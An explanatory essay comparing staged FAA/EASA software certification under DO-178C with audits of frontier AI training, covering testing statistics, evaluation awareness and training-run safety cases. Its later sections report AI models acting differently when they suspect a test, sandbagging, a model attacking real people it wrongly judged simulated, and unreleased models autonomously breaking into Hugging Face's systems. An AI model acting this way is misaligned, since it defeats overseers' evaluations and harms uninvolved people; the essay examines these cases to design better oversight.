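# Staged airborne software oversight as a template for auditing AI development

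## How aviation authorities oversee software while it is being written

Airborne software runs on an aircraft's own computers, where it moves control surfaces, regulates engines, detects other traffic and shows the crew their airspeed. In the United States and Europe, a public authority approves this software before the aircraft enters service. The authority agrees the developer's plan at the outset, audits the work at several points during development, and lets authorised engineers within the industry carry out many of the checks. Anyone designing audits of AI developers could borrow from this arrangement, because an AI model also takes shape over months inside a company before outsiders can examine it.

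### Applicant, authority and standard

The applicant is the company that asks for approval. It may build aircraft, engines or a single piece of equipment, and it often buys the software from a supplier. The authority is the public body that approves aircraft designs. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in Europe it is the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

Neither body approves software as a standalone product. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the agency's instructions to its own certification staff, software is always approved as part of a type certificate (which covers the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller), a later change to one, or an authorisation for an item of equipment. The approved design includes the software's requirements, design description, source code and executable code. If a second aircraft model uses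 the same autopilot code, the applicant needs approval again, but may reuse any evidence unaffected by the change of aircraft.

In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) see some merit in this habit. The two NASA researchers reconstructed, for the FAA, the reasoning behind the main software standard. They concluded that it is hard to judge in the abstract whether the evidence for a piece of software is good enough, because the answer depends on what a particular project's documents contain.

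Aviation regulations contain very little on how to write software. The detail is in the standard DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote together. The first version dates from 1982 and the current one from 2011, which the authorities recognised in 2013. Following the standard is one accepted way to show compliance. An applicant can propose another, but the FAA may then have to develop new guidance just for that project.

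DO-178C sets objectives, such as "high-level requirements are verifiable", and suggests activities for meeting them. The applicant may substitute other activities if the authority agrees. *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) found nothing in the standard that requires a company to finish one phase before starting the next. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes an avionics project at the highest level of rigour that worked in short repeated cycles and still met the standard in full. This flexibility is relevant to AI, where developers constantly return to earlier phases.

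### From failure condition to software level

The amount of evidence an applicant must provide depends on how much harm the software could do. Safety engineers assess what would happen if each aircraft function stopped working or worked incorrectly. They place the worst outcome in one of five classes of failure condition, from catastrophic to no effect. Software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure condition is level A, and the levels descend to E, which corresponds to no effect. The software level determines which DO-178C objectives apply.

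| Software level | Failure condition | Worst effect | Objectives | Objectives needing independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 or 33 |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | 18 or 21 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin; heavier crew workload; possible injuries | 62 | 5 or 8 |
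| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some inconvenience or discomfort | 26 | 2 or 5 |
| E | No effect | None on safety or operation | 0 | 0 |

Ribeiro and colleagues and Umer give the same objective counts for levels A to D, and level E has no objectives. The figures in the last column are less certain. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a page from a vendor of testing tools, gives the higher figures, while other published tallies give the lower ones. They differ by three at every level, probably because the sources treat one group of three objectives differently. Anyone who needs the exact number for a contract or a rule can get it by counting the entries in Annex A of the standard.

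The largest increase in the table is from level D to level C, which adds 36 objectives. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independent checking of twelve more, by either count, and more thorough testing.

According to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from another tool vendor, independence here means only that someone other than the developer of an item checks it. For example, the programmer who writes a routine may not write the tests of its detailed requirements, but may write tests of the broader requirements above them. The checker can work for the same company and even report to the same manager, so an AI policy reader should not take "independent verification" in an aviation document to mean verification by an outside auditor.

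A separate safety assessment, not DO-178C itself, sets the software level, which matters for anyone who wants to copy this scheme. Holloway and Graydon point out that much depends on that assessment being right. If the assessors grade a level A function as level D, the developer will meet every requirement it is given, but critical errors will be more likely to go undetected.

DO-178C depends on the safety assessment for more than the software's grade. Almost all of the standard concerns whether software meets its requirements. Software that does so is safe only if the safety assessment has already put everything needed for safety into those requirements. Developers also add their own requirements as they work, called derived requirements, and must send these back to the safety engineers for the same reason. Holloway and Graydon doubt that software development and safety assessment can stay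 separate forever as software takes over more of the aircraft.

Holloway and Graydon looked for explanations of why each software level in DO-178C gets the objectives it does, and often found none in the standard or its companion volume. The committee that drafted the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed. Its members agreed much less on why, and least of all on why a given objective belongs at one level and not another. The grading therefore rests on the consensus of experienced engineers. An AI authority that wanted a similar scale would have to build such a consensus or find a better basis.

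### One level A function from plan to approval

Suppose a company is developing a flight control computer. (The example and its numbers are fictitious.) One function limits how far the rudder can swing as the aircraft speeds up, because full rudder at cruising speed could tear off the fin. The safety assessment finds that a wrong limit could destroy the aircraft, so the function is level A. The sequence of four reviews below follows *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), the FAA order that described them all in detail.

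Before anyone writes requirements for the limiter, the company draws up five plans. The most important to the authority is the certification plan, in which the company sets out how it will develop the software and show compliance. The other four cover development, verification, quality assurance and version control. The company reviews and corrects the plans itself, then places them under configuration control so that nobody can change them without leaving a record.

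The first stage review, the planning review, comes next. The reviewers check whether a company that followed these plans would meet every applicable objective. They also go back over the safety assessment and the software level. If the limiter should be level A and the plans treat it as level C, the error is easier to correct now than later, because no code exists yet.

Development follows in four steps, which *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* lays out in order.

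According to the 2014 paper, the company first writes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do to meet the aircraft's needs. One might read "above 250 knots, hold the rudder within 6 degrees of centre". Another might cover the case where two airspeed sensors disagree. The company then produces the design and the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from and specify even how the limiter interpolates between two entries in a table of speeds. Programmers then write the source code, and in the last step engineers load the executable program onto the actual flight computer.

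The company has to check the output of each step. For high-level requirements at level A there are seven objectives, which *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists from a working project. The requirements must:

- comply with the system requirements
- be accurate and consistent
- suit the target computer
- be verifiable
- conform to the company's written standards
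- be traceable to the system requirements
- rest on accurate algorithms

A requirement to keep the rudder "within 6 degrees of centre" is verifiable, unlike one to "limit the rudder sensibly". At level D, only three of the seven criteria apply: compliance, accuracy and consistency, and traceability.

The development review takes place when a representative portion of the requirements, design and code, typically at least half, is complete and the company has reviewed it. By then, reviewers can judge how the team works in practice, and the team can still apply corrections to the remaining work. Reviewers work mainly by sampling. They might pick the requirement about disagreeing sensors and trace it up to the aircraft-level need and down to the lines of code. They also read documents, interview engineers and check quality assurance records. If the team has departed from its plan for a good reason,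 the applicant and the FAA can agree on the change and record it.

Verification consists of reviews, analyses and tests. The software level determines how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code's logic. The third stage review, the verification review, also takes place around the halfway point, when about half of the verification and test data is ready. By then, the development data should be complete, the test cases should be documented and run at least informally, and the test environment should be under control. The reviewers assess whether the testing, once finished, will show that the company has built the product it specified.

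The final review comes after the last build, when verification is complete and the applicant has held its own review to confirm that all the records and the build agree. Reviewers pay special attention to the configuration index, which identifies the exact version of the software, and the accomplishment summary, in which the applicant gives its final account of how it complied. They can examine all the objectives for the software's level, and the applicant has to address every outstanding problem report before approval.

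A delegate, a person or company unit authorised to act on the authority's behalf, can stand in for FAA staff in much of this process. The FAA allowed delegates to conduct reviews on site and from a desk. Under the order, the applicant makes its data available to the authority, an authorised delegate, or both for each of the four reviews. The reviews also let the FAA observe its delegates' work.

A compliance finding is a formal determination that the applicant has met a rule or objective. In the 2003 order, however, "finding" on its own means that a reviewer has identified a failure to show compliance. An "observation" is a suggestion for improving the process, which the applicant need not act on before approval.

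### What became of the four reviews

The four stage reviews of airborne software were never quite a fixed FAA procedure, though accounts often present them as one. The text that described them is no longer in force.

Between 1998 and 2002 the FAA issued a series of notices on software, including a January 2001 notice on the review process. Order 8110.49, dated 3 June 2003, merged them. Its second chapter named the four reviews and gave the timing, data and criteria for each, but included a note that some projects might combine reviews and others might need more than four.

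On 10 April 2017, Change 2 to the order, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), removed that chapter's pages describing the individual reviews "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews". It also deleted the third chapter, on how closely the FAA should involve itself in a project, except for some worksheets. Order 8110.49A replaced the document on 29 March 2018 and dropped chapters 5 to 16, whose topics the FAA had either moved to advisory circulars or abandoned. It keeps a short chapter on reviews, another on inspections to confirm that the software under test is the right version, and the worksheets.

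The FAA's *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* page, last updated in May 2024, lists Order 8110.49A and Advisory Circular 20-115D. The FAA accepts the DO-178C standard through the circular. Under the order, certification staff decide the scope and number of reviews, "if any", for each project. They weigh the software level, the size and novelty of the product, the applicant's record with the standard and the experience of the available delegates, among other things.

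The FAA's optional worksheets show how it approaches that choice. Staff score a project on 25 criteria, for a maximum of 212 points, and give more points for experienced applicants, capable delegates and familiar technology. A level A project that scores under 130 gets high involvement from the authority, and even a perfect score lowers that only to medium. Level D gets low involvement whatever the score. A company with no certification history and a novel product would start with a poor score, and an AI developer would be in roughly that position in the first years of a similar regime. The FAA introduced its flexibility in 2017 after long practice with applicants it knew, so this is weak support for starting an AI regime with optional reviews.

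Applicants and engineers still use the stages in practice, although the text that described them is no longer in force. LDRA advises applicants to go through "stage of involvement" audits, the industry's name for the stage reviews, and engineers number them one to four.

EASA takes an approach close to the FAA's and accepts the same standard under its European number, ED-12C. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the applicant should satisfy all the objectives for the assigned software level and produce all the associated records. EASA also described its own stage reviews in a certification memorandum on software, SWCEH-002. A company that sells aircraft in both Europe and the United States can therefore work to one standard and prepare largely the same evidence.

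### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. It is built around a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. Programmers write the code that trains and runs the network, but the training process sets the weights, adjusting them automatically and repeatedly until the outputs improve.

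In pre-training, the first stage, the developer assembles an enormous collection of text, computer code and often images. The network predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training code compares the prediction with the actual next fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. This continues for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge and skill, but it tends to continue a text when the user wanted an answer.

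Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. Developers usually start with examples of good responses, then move to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training code then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. Much of a model's skill at long tasks comes from this stage, as do many of its habits, including some the developer did not intend.

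Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. These let engineers recover from a crash, compare the model with earlier versions, or go back and train it differently. The developer can make several post-trained versions from one pre-trained checkpoint and may test many of them before choosing one.

The company's own staff often start using a model well before the public can. During this internal deployment, the model may write the company's software, run experiments or help train the next model. The company then releases the model, usually through an app or a paid API for other companies' software, and sometimes by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The developer commonly adds standing instructions, filters and connections to other tools to a hosted model, and can change any of these, or the model itself, after release. These stages overlap,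 so staff may already be relying on one checkpoint while training continues on the next.

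## Choosing between audits during development and tests of the finished system

An authority that oversees AI developers has to decide how much to rely on audits during development and how much on tests of the finished system. Aviation authorities expect both, and would not approve a flight computer just because it passed its tests. The main reason is statistical, and it applies to AI models with some changes.

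### Why tests cannot show that a failure is very rare

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for small p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 100 runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3%, and 1,000 rule out rates above about 0.3%.

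The same rule works for hours of operation. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is fewer than one in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that even if a critical system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure from that system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

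In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated that if a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they add that such systems cost so much that a tester can rarely afford more than ten.

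Fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward would still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bug fixes. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for flight, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years. The bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less.

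A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. This is awkward for an AI developer who retrains a model after a bad test result, because the extra training may change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the failed test.

As an exception, Butler and Finelli accept that testing can demonstrate extreme reliability for a system that handles few inputs in service and that testers can run much faster than real time. If the system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is about 16 months. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to them. AI models fall in between. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, far more cheaply than an aircraft maker can add flight computers,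 but its customers can also run thousands of copies.

Suppose customers ask for a million runs a day, where a run is one task that the model carries out from start to finish.

| Test runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this would allow in use |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 a day |
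| 1.1 billion | about 3 in 1.1 billion | 1 a year |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero, but the tests alone cannot show whether it is. The last row illustrates a general rule that, to rule out more than one failure a year, a developer needs about as many clean test runs as its customers will generate in three years. A rate of 300 failures a day may be tolerable if the failure is a badly formatted table, but it is plainly not tolerable if the failure is an agent sabotaging its user's code.

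The calculation also assumes someone recognises every failure. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. When an agent has spent hours changing a large program, checking its changes may take most of the effort.

None of this proves that audits do better than tests. Littlewood and Strigini ask a similar question about development methods, which is how much to trust a method's next product if every earlier one has met its reliability target. With n successes and no other information, they estimate the chance of another success as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product therefore still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. They conclude that a good method by itself supports "only modest claims". Adding clean test results increases confidence, but not dramatically.

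So the statistics weaken the case for testing as proof of extreme reliability, but they don't show that audits can prove it either. Audits offer a different way to find faults. In the rudder example, two airspeed sensors might disagree once in a million flights. Ordinary test flying would probably never produce that case, but a reviewer who traces the requirement can notice in an afternoon that nobody wrote the code to handle it.

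### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n rule also requires test runs to resemble runs in use. Littlewood and Strigini consider this demanding even for ordinary software, since the same program can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another. But the rudder limiter gives the same output for the same inputs and internal state, whether on a bench or in the air. A frontier model may recognise that it is probably in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result.

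It is now common for AI models to consider that they might be in a test. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2, which comes closer to showing whether the model does. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and scored transcripts of its automated audits for signs of test awareness. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the scorer linked that awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The post criticises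 Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. According to a summary of his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they induced it. If that holds generally, tests make models look safer than they are.

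Test awareness could severely weaken the upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, which it does in 96% of 10,000 runs. Only the other 400 runs are informative. Even if all 400 are clean and resemble real use, the bound is 3 in 400, which at a million runs a day allows 7,500 failures a day instead of 300. This assumption is pessimistic, and AISI's figure does not establish it. But a tester who cannot measure the effect of awareness does not know whether the effective sample size is 10,000 or 400. Running more tests of the same kind does not help much, since the model will recognise most of those too.

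Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in AISI's own testing in which a model acted against real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

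During development, auditors can examine training data, logs and records of the developer's decisions, which tests of the finished model do not normally include. This evidence stays the same whether or not a model detects signs of a test, though evaluation awareness may still affect tests of intermediate checkpoints.

### Harm before release

Tests of a finished system also come late. An aircraft can do little harm to the public before its first flight, but a developer can use a model for months before releasing it, and thieves can steal it as soon as it exists.

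METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, made this argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). The paper describes three dangers that a test just before release would miss. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could secretly misuse the model, or the model could pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR also observes that training is harder to undo than use or release. A company can switch off access to a model, but it has to guard the weights for as long as it holds them.

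There was little direct evidence of the third danger until July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the models did this autonomously during safety testing before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that the incident arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, and that testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. The accounts are compatible because developers test models throughout development. By the time an outside evaluator received a release candidate, the break-in would already have happened.

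An outside auditor might have caught the gap in OpenAI's monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not running its monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. An auditor could easily have made the same mistake, but asking which test runs the monitoring covers does not require predicting a model's abilities, and the answer would have exposed the gap.

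After the incident, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. It now requires closer monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which takes roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI made these changes partly because of the breach and partly because another of its models had come close to the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging earlier, while AI is still in development.

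The incident is also a warning to testers, since the harm occurred during a test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests. An authority that requires dangerous-capability tests at any stage should also require precautions like these.

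Besides timing, Apollo Research gives two reasons why testing the final checkpoint is not enough. One is evaluation awareness. The other is that much of the risk depends on the company around the model, including whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning, which questioning the model cannot reveal. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Apollo is working to become one, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, though METR reached much of the same diagnosis without proposing that role.

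### The case for testing what the developer ships

Someone who prefers testing the finished system can still object that an audit of a training run examines something the public will never use. The developer may train a checkpoint further after the audit, and the filters and tools it adds later also affect what the system does. AISI's guidance on when to test lists web search, fine-tuning for a specialised field and longer inputs among the changes that may call for new tests. An aircraft authority avoids this problem by checking in the final review that the records match the exact version of the software it approves. Without an equivalent step, an AI auditor's findings could fail to apply to the model the public receives.

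Tests also measure a model's behaviour, whereas an audit can become a check of paperwork. A developer might follow an approved plan exactly and still produce a model that lies, because nobody yet knows which training methods reliably prevent lying. Even in aviation, Holloway and Graydon found that the objectives in DO-178C rest largely on expert consensus. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, and argues that where they can, those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He accepts that measurement will not be practical everywhere.

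Testing is very effective for failures that are not especially rare. If a model fails once in 1,000 runs, the chance that 10,000 independent runs all miss the failure is about 1 in 22,000. The tester does not need to know why the model fails or how training produced the fault. Tests for dangerous capabilities are easier still in one respect, because the tester does not have to estimate a rate. A single success shows that a model can, for example, find and exploit a serious software flaw. A negative result is less certain, since the model may be sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

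Tests of the finished system also need less access to a company's secrets. An evaluator can learn a good deal through the interface customers use, and can run the same tests on competing models. Auditing a training run may expose what Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls "some of the most sensitive IP in the world".

The practical drawback of testing the finished system is that evaluators cannot start until a release candidate exists, and every day they spend on it may delay the release. Axios describes evaluators under pressure from both the pace of development and the rising cost of computing, and IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* says that outside testers lack the time and access for rigorous work. Apollo Research points out that assessors can examine a training run while it is under way, so they need not hold up the release. This advantage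 disappears if the authority makes the developer wait for approval at each stage.

### Putting a number on acceptable risk

The most ambitious way to test finished systems would be for an authority to publish a maximum failure rate and require developers to show that their systems stay below it. Levy and Perl propose such a scheme in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), arguing that laws such as the EU AI Act demand acceptable risk without defining it in figures. Ordinary benchmarks do not fill this gap. Levy and Perl cite work in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after trivial changes to the wording or layout.

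In their first stage, the authority sets two things: an acceptable probability of failure, and the range of inputs to which it applies. In the second, a tester estimates the system's failure rate over that range without looking inside it. The tester:

1. takes an input that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies of it
2. records, for each copy, how much confidence the system gives to its highest-ranked wrong answer
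3. checks whether those confidence scores follow a bell curve, and transforms them mathematically if they do not
4. uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross the chosen threshold
5. repeats the process for a random set of inputs and averages the results, with a margin of error

The fourth step avoids the 3/n rule by projecting how often the system will fail from how close it comes to failing, so the method does not have to wait for failures. Levy and Perl report a comparison on small collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, for which researchers could calculate the exact answer. The estimates were within 1% of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

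The projection is reliable only if the curve fits, and the rarer the failure, the further the projection extends beyond the tester's data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that scores do not always fit the curve, for example when language models are faced with random typing errors. They also exclude deliberate attacks, which rules out much of the misuse that worries AI regulators. The method also needs many inputs, because its margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 1.8 million to guarantee an average to within 0.001 at 95% confidence. That may be enough for a braking system that has to recognise obstacles. A test for a frontier model is harder even to define, because an agent working for hours on an open-ended task has no fixed list of right and wrong answers.

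Levy and Perl cite aviation's 10⁻⁹ target as evidence that quantitative thresholds are possible for very complex systems, but according to Littlewood and Strigini, the airliner figure excludes software faults. Aviation regulators set a number for the aircraft's systems and rely on the discipline of DO-178C for the software, because nobody could verify such a number for software by testing. An AI authority that wanted a measured failure rate for the model itself would be asking for more than aviation regulators do.

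The first stage of the proposal is still useful. How many failures of a given kind the public should tolerate is a political question, and if an authority publishes its answer, everyone can see whether a test was large enough. If the authority accepts at most one failure in 10,000 runs, for example, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, so a report based on 500 is plainly inadequate.

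### Which risks each method can detect

METR criticizes testing before release but says it is likely necessary and can prevent serious harm, such as criminals using a public model for hacking. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether a model's hidden aims would be easier to detect during training than afterwards. If those aims never become visible, neither method will detect them. Ashmore and Levy and Perl, who favor testing, accept that there are limits to what anyone can measure. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about which risks deserve the most effort.

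| Risk | Audits during development | Tests of the finished system |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or misuse before release | Can check security and access | Too late |
| Harm during training, testing or internal deployment | Can check monitoring and containment | Too late |
| Bad tendency that later training conceals | May see it in earlier checkpoints or records | Likely to miss it |
| Fault introduced by a late change, filter or tool | Likely to miss it | Can find it quickly if it is common |
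| Approved methods that do not work | May miss it | Can find it if failures are common |
| Very rare failure in use | May find a cause, but cannot establish the rate | Cannot rule it out |
| Hidden aim that never shows | Misses it | Misses it |

The third row has the weakest evidence. Apollo argues that a model might reason openly about deceiving its trainers, and that further training might then remove the visible reasoning but leave the aim. The company concedes that nobody has yet seen such a model emerge outside experiments. The first two rows have stronger support, from the Hugging Face incident and from the fact that stolen weights can be used before a model is released. They would justify some oversight during development even if Apollo were wrong about hidden aims.

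Neither method does much good if its scope is wrong. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

AISI's guidance suggests combining the two approaches by testing at intervals timed by events. A developer would test when a model in training outperforms the best existing models on general benchmarks, and again after a major update or when it connects the model to new tools. It could also test after outside developments that let users get more out of a model already on the market. An authority that can add only one checkpoint test to the one before release could sensibly choose METR's minimum, which is a test for dangerous capabilities before the company's own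 staff begin to use the model widely.

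## Getting the plan agreed before training starts

Auditors who check work during development need something to compare it with. In aviation they use the certification plan, which the company in the rudder example writes before anyone drafts a requirement. An AI developer could write an equivalent plan before each training run. OpenAI said in September 2026 that such documents should exist, but its own executives decide whether they are good enough.

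### What the certification plan contains

DO-178C lists what the applicant has to put in the plan. For the rudder limiter, the company would describe:

- the system, including which functions of the flight computer depend on software and which on hardware
- the software, including how the design stops a fault in one function from spreading to another
- the software level, the failure conditions that justify it, and the proposed means of compliance
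- the life cycle, meaning the processes the team will follow and how they will meet the objectives for level A
- the records the team will produce, and which of them it will send to the authority
- the schedule, so that the authority can plan its reviews
- anything out of the ordinary, such as alternative methods, code from an older product, or tools whose output nobody will check

Under the FAA's 2003 order, the company's quality assurance staff evaluated the plans before the planning review. Reviewers then looked at the records of the company's internal checks and, above level D, at its written standards for requirements, design and code.

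The reviewers checked whether the plans would meet the objectives and whether the company had set transition criteria, which are the conditions for moving from one activity to the next. For example, a team might decide that a second engineer must review each requirement before anyone codes it. The FAA did not expect the plans to be final at this point, and the order accepts that planning may continue throughout a project.

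### What the agreement commits each side to

When the authority agrees to a certification plan, it accepts that the company can show compliance by carrying out the plan. It does not promise to approve the software, because the company still has to produce the evidence and reviewers may find it inadequate. Agreeing on the plan lets the company learn whether the authority objects to its methods before it has used them for years.

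In return, the company accepts that later reviews will judge its work against the plan. DO-178C requires it to send the authority at least the certification plan, the configuration index and the accomplishment summary. Most other records stay with the company, where reviewers can sample them. The company has to explain in the accomplishment summary where the work departed from the plan, so the authority should still learn before approval of any departure that nobody mentioned at the time.

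Plans often change, so the company revises the document under configuration control and asks the authority to agree to any significant change. Reviewers can settle smaller changes during a stage review. The changes that require the most extra work come from the safety assessment. If engineers discover halfway through that the failure of a level C function can destroy the aircraft, the company has to meet nine more objectives, and the number that need independent checking rises by 25. Some of these requirements apply to work the company thought it had finished.

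### What an AI developer would have to state

The idea of justifying an AI system before it is finished is a few years old. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training and fine-tuning as development. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes safety documentation for frontier AI that draws partly on aviation software practice.

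A training plan that an outsider could check would have to cover at least the following:

- Intended capabilities and uses. The developer describes the skills the run should improve, the tools and networks the model will reach during training, and which staff will use the checkpoints.
- Hazards. These include side effects, such as better hacking from training on ordinary programming.
- Data and reward sources. The developer identifies the training tasks, who or what scores the attempts, and how it checks the scoring.
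- Tests and pass marks. For each test, the developer fixes the timing, the number of runs and the worst acceptable result before it sees any results.
- Stop conditions. These are events that pause the run, such as a failed test or an unanswered alarm.
- Authority to halt. The plan identifies who can stop the run, including at night, and who can restart it.

Developers often use one model to score another, which raises the same problem as an aviation tool whose output nobody checks. If the scoring model rewards a convincing report of a finished task, training will produce convincing reports whether or not the task is finished. DO-178C requires the applicant to qualify an aviation tool like this by showing that it is reliable enough for its job. An AI developer could do something similar by having people rescore a random sample of outputs and reporting how often they disagree with the scoring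 model.

Pass marks are harder to borrow from aviation. Aviation engineers derive most of their tests from requirements, but a trained model has few requirements precise enough for that, even when its developer publishes a specification of its intended behavior. The developer therefore has to choose a pass mark and defend it. Fixing it in advance at least prevents the team from deciding that a bad result is tolerable after seeing it.

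### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, describes the closest existing arrangement to a planning review. OpenAI says structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, a structured argument with evidence about the risk. OpenAI calls that a "north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unforeseen complexity.

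*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the documentation required by OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines. The team has to explain how it reviews training data and repairs flawed tasks that a model could exploit for a high score, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the run. It also has to keep tamper-proof records of what the model did in training, tests and internal deployment.

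A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The training team has to reply to it. Next the documents go to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is personally responsible for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews.

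The guidelines also require pauses during the run. A run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing every affected run. These rules are stricter than those OpenAI described a month earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), under which staff were "expected to pause" the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company added in November that a run stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and that research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

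The new guidelines let a single unconvinced reviewer stop a run. This is a real change from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 policy on severe risks, under which an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice. But the reviewers with a veto are all senior leaders at OpenAI. Board-level safety bodies can see the documents, and auditors are to have enough access to verify them, but neither has a veto.

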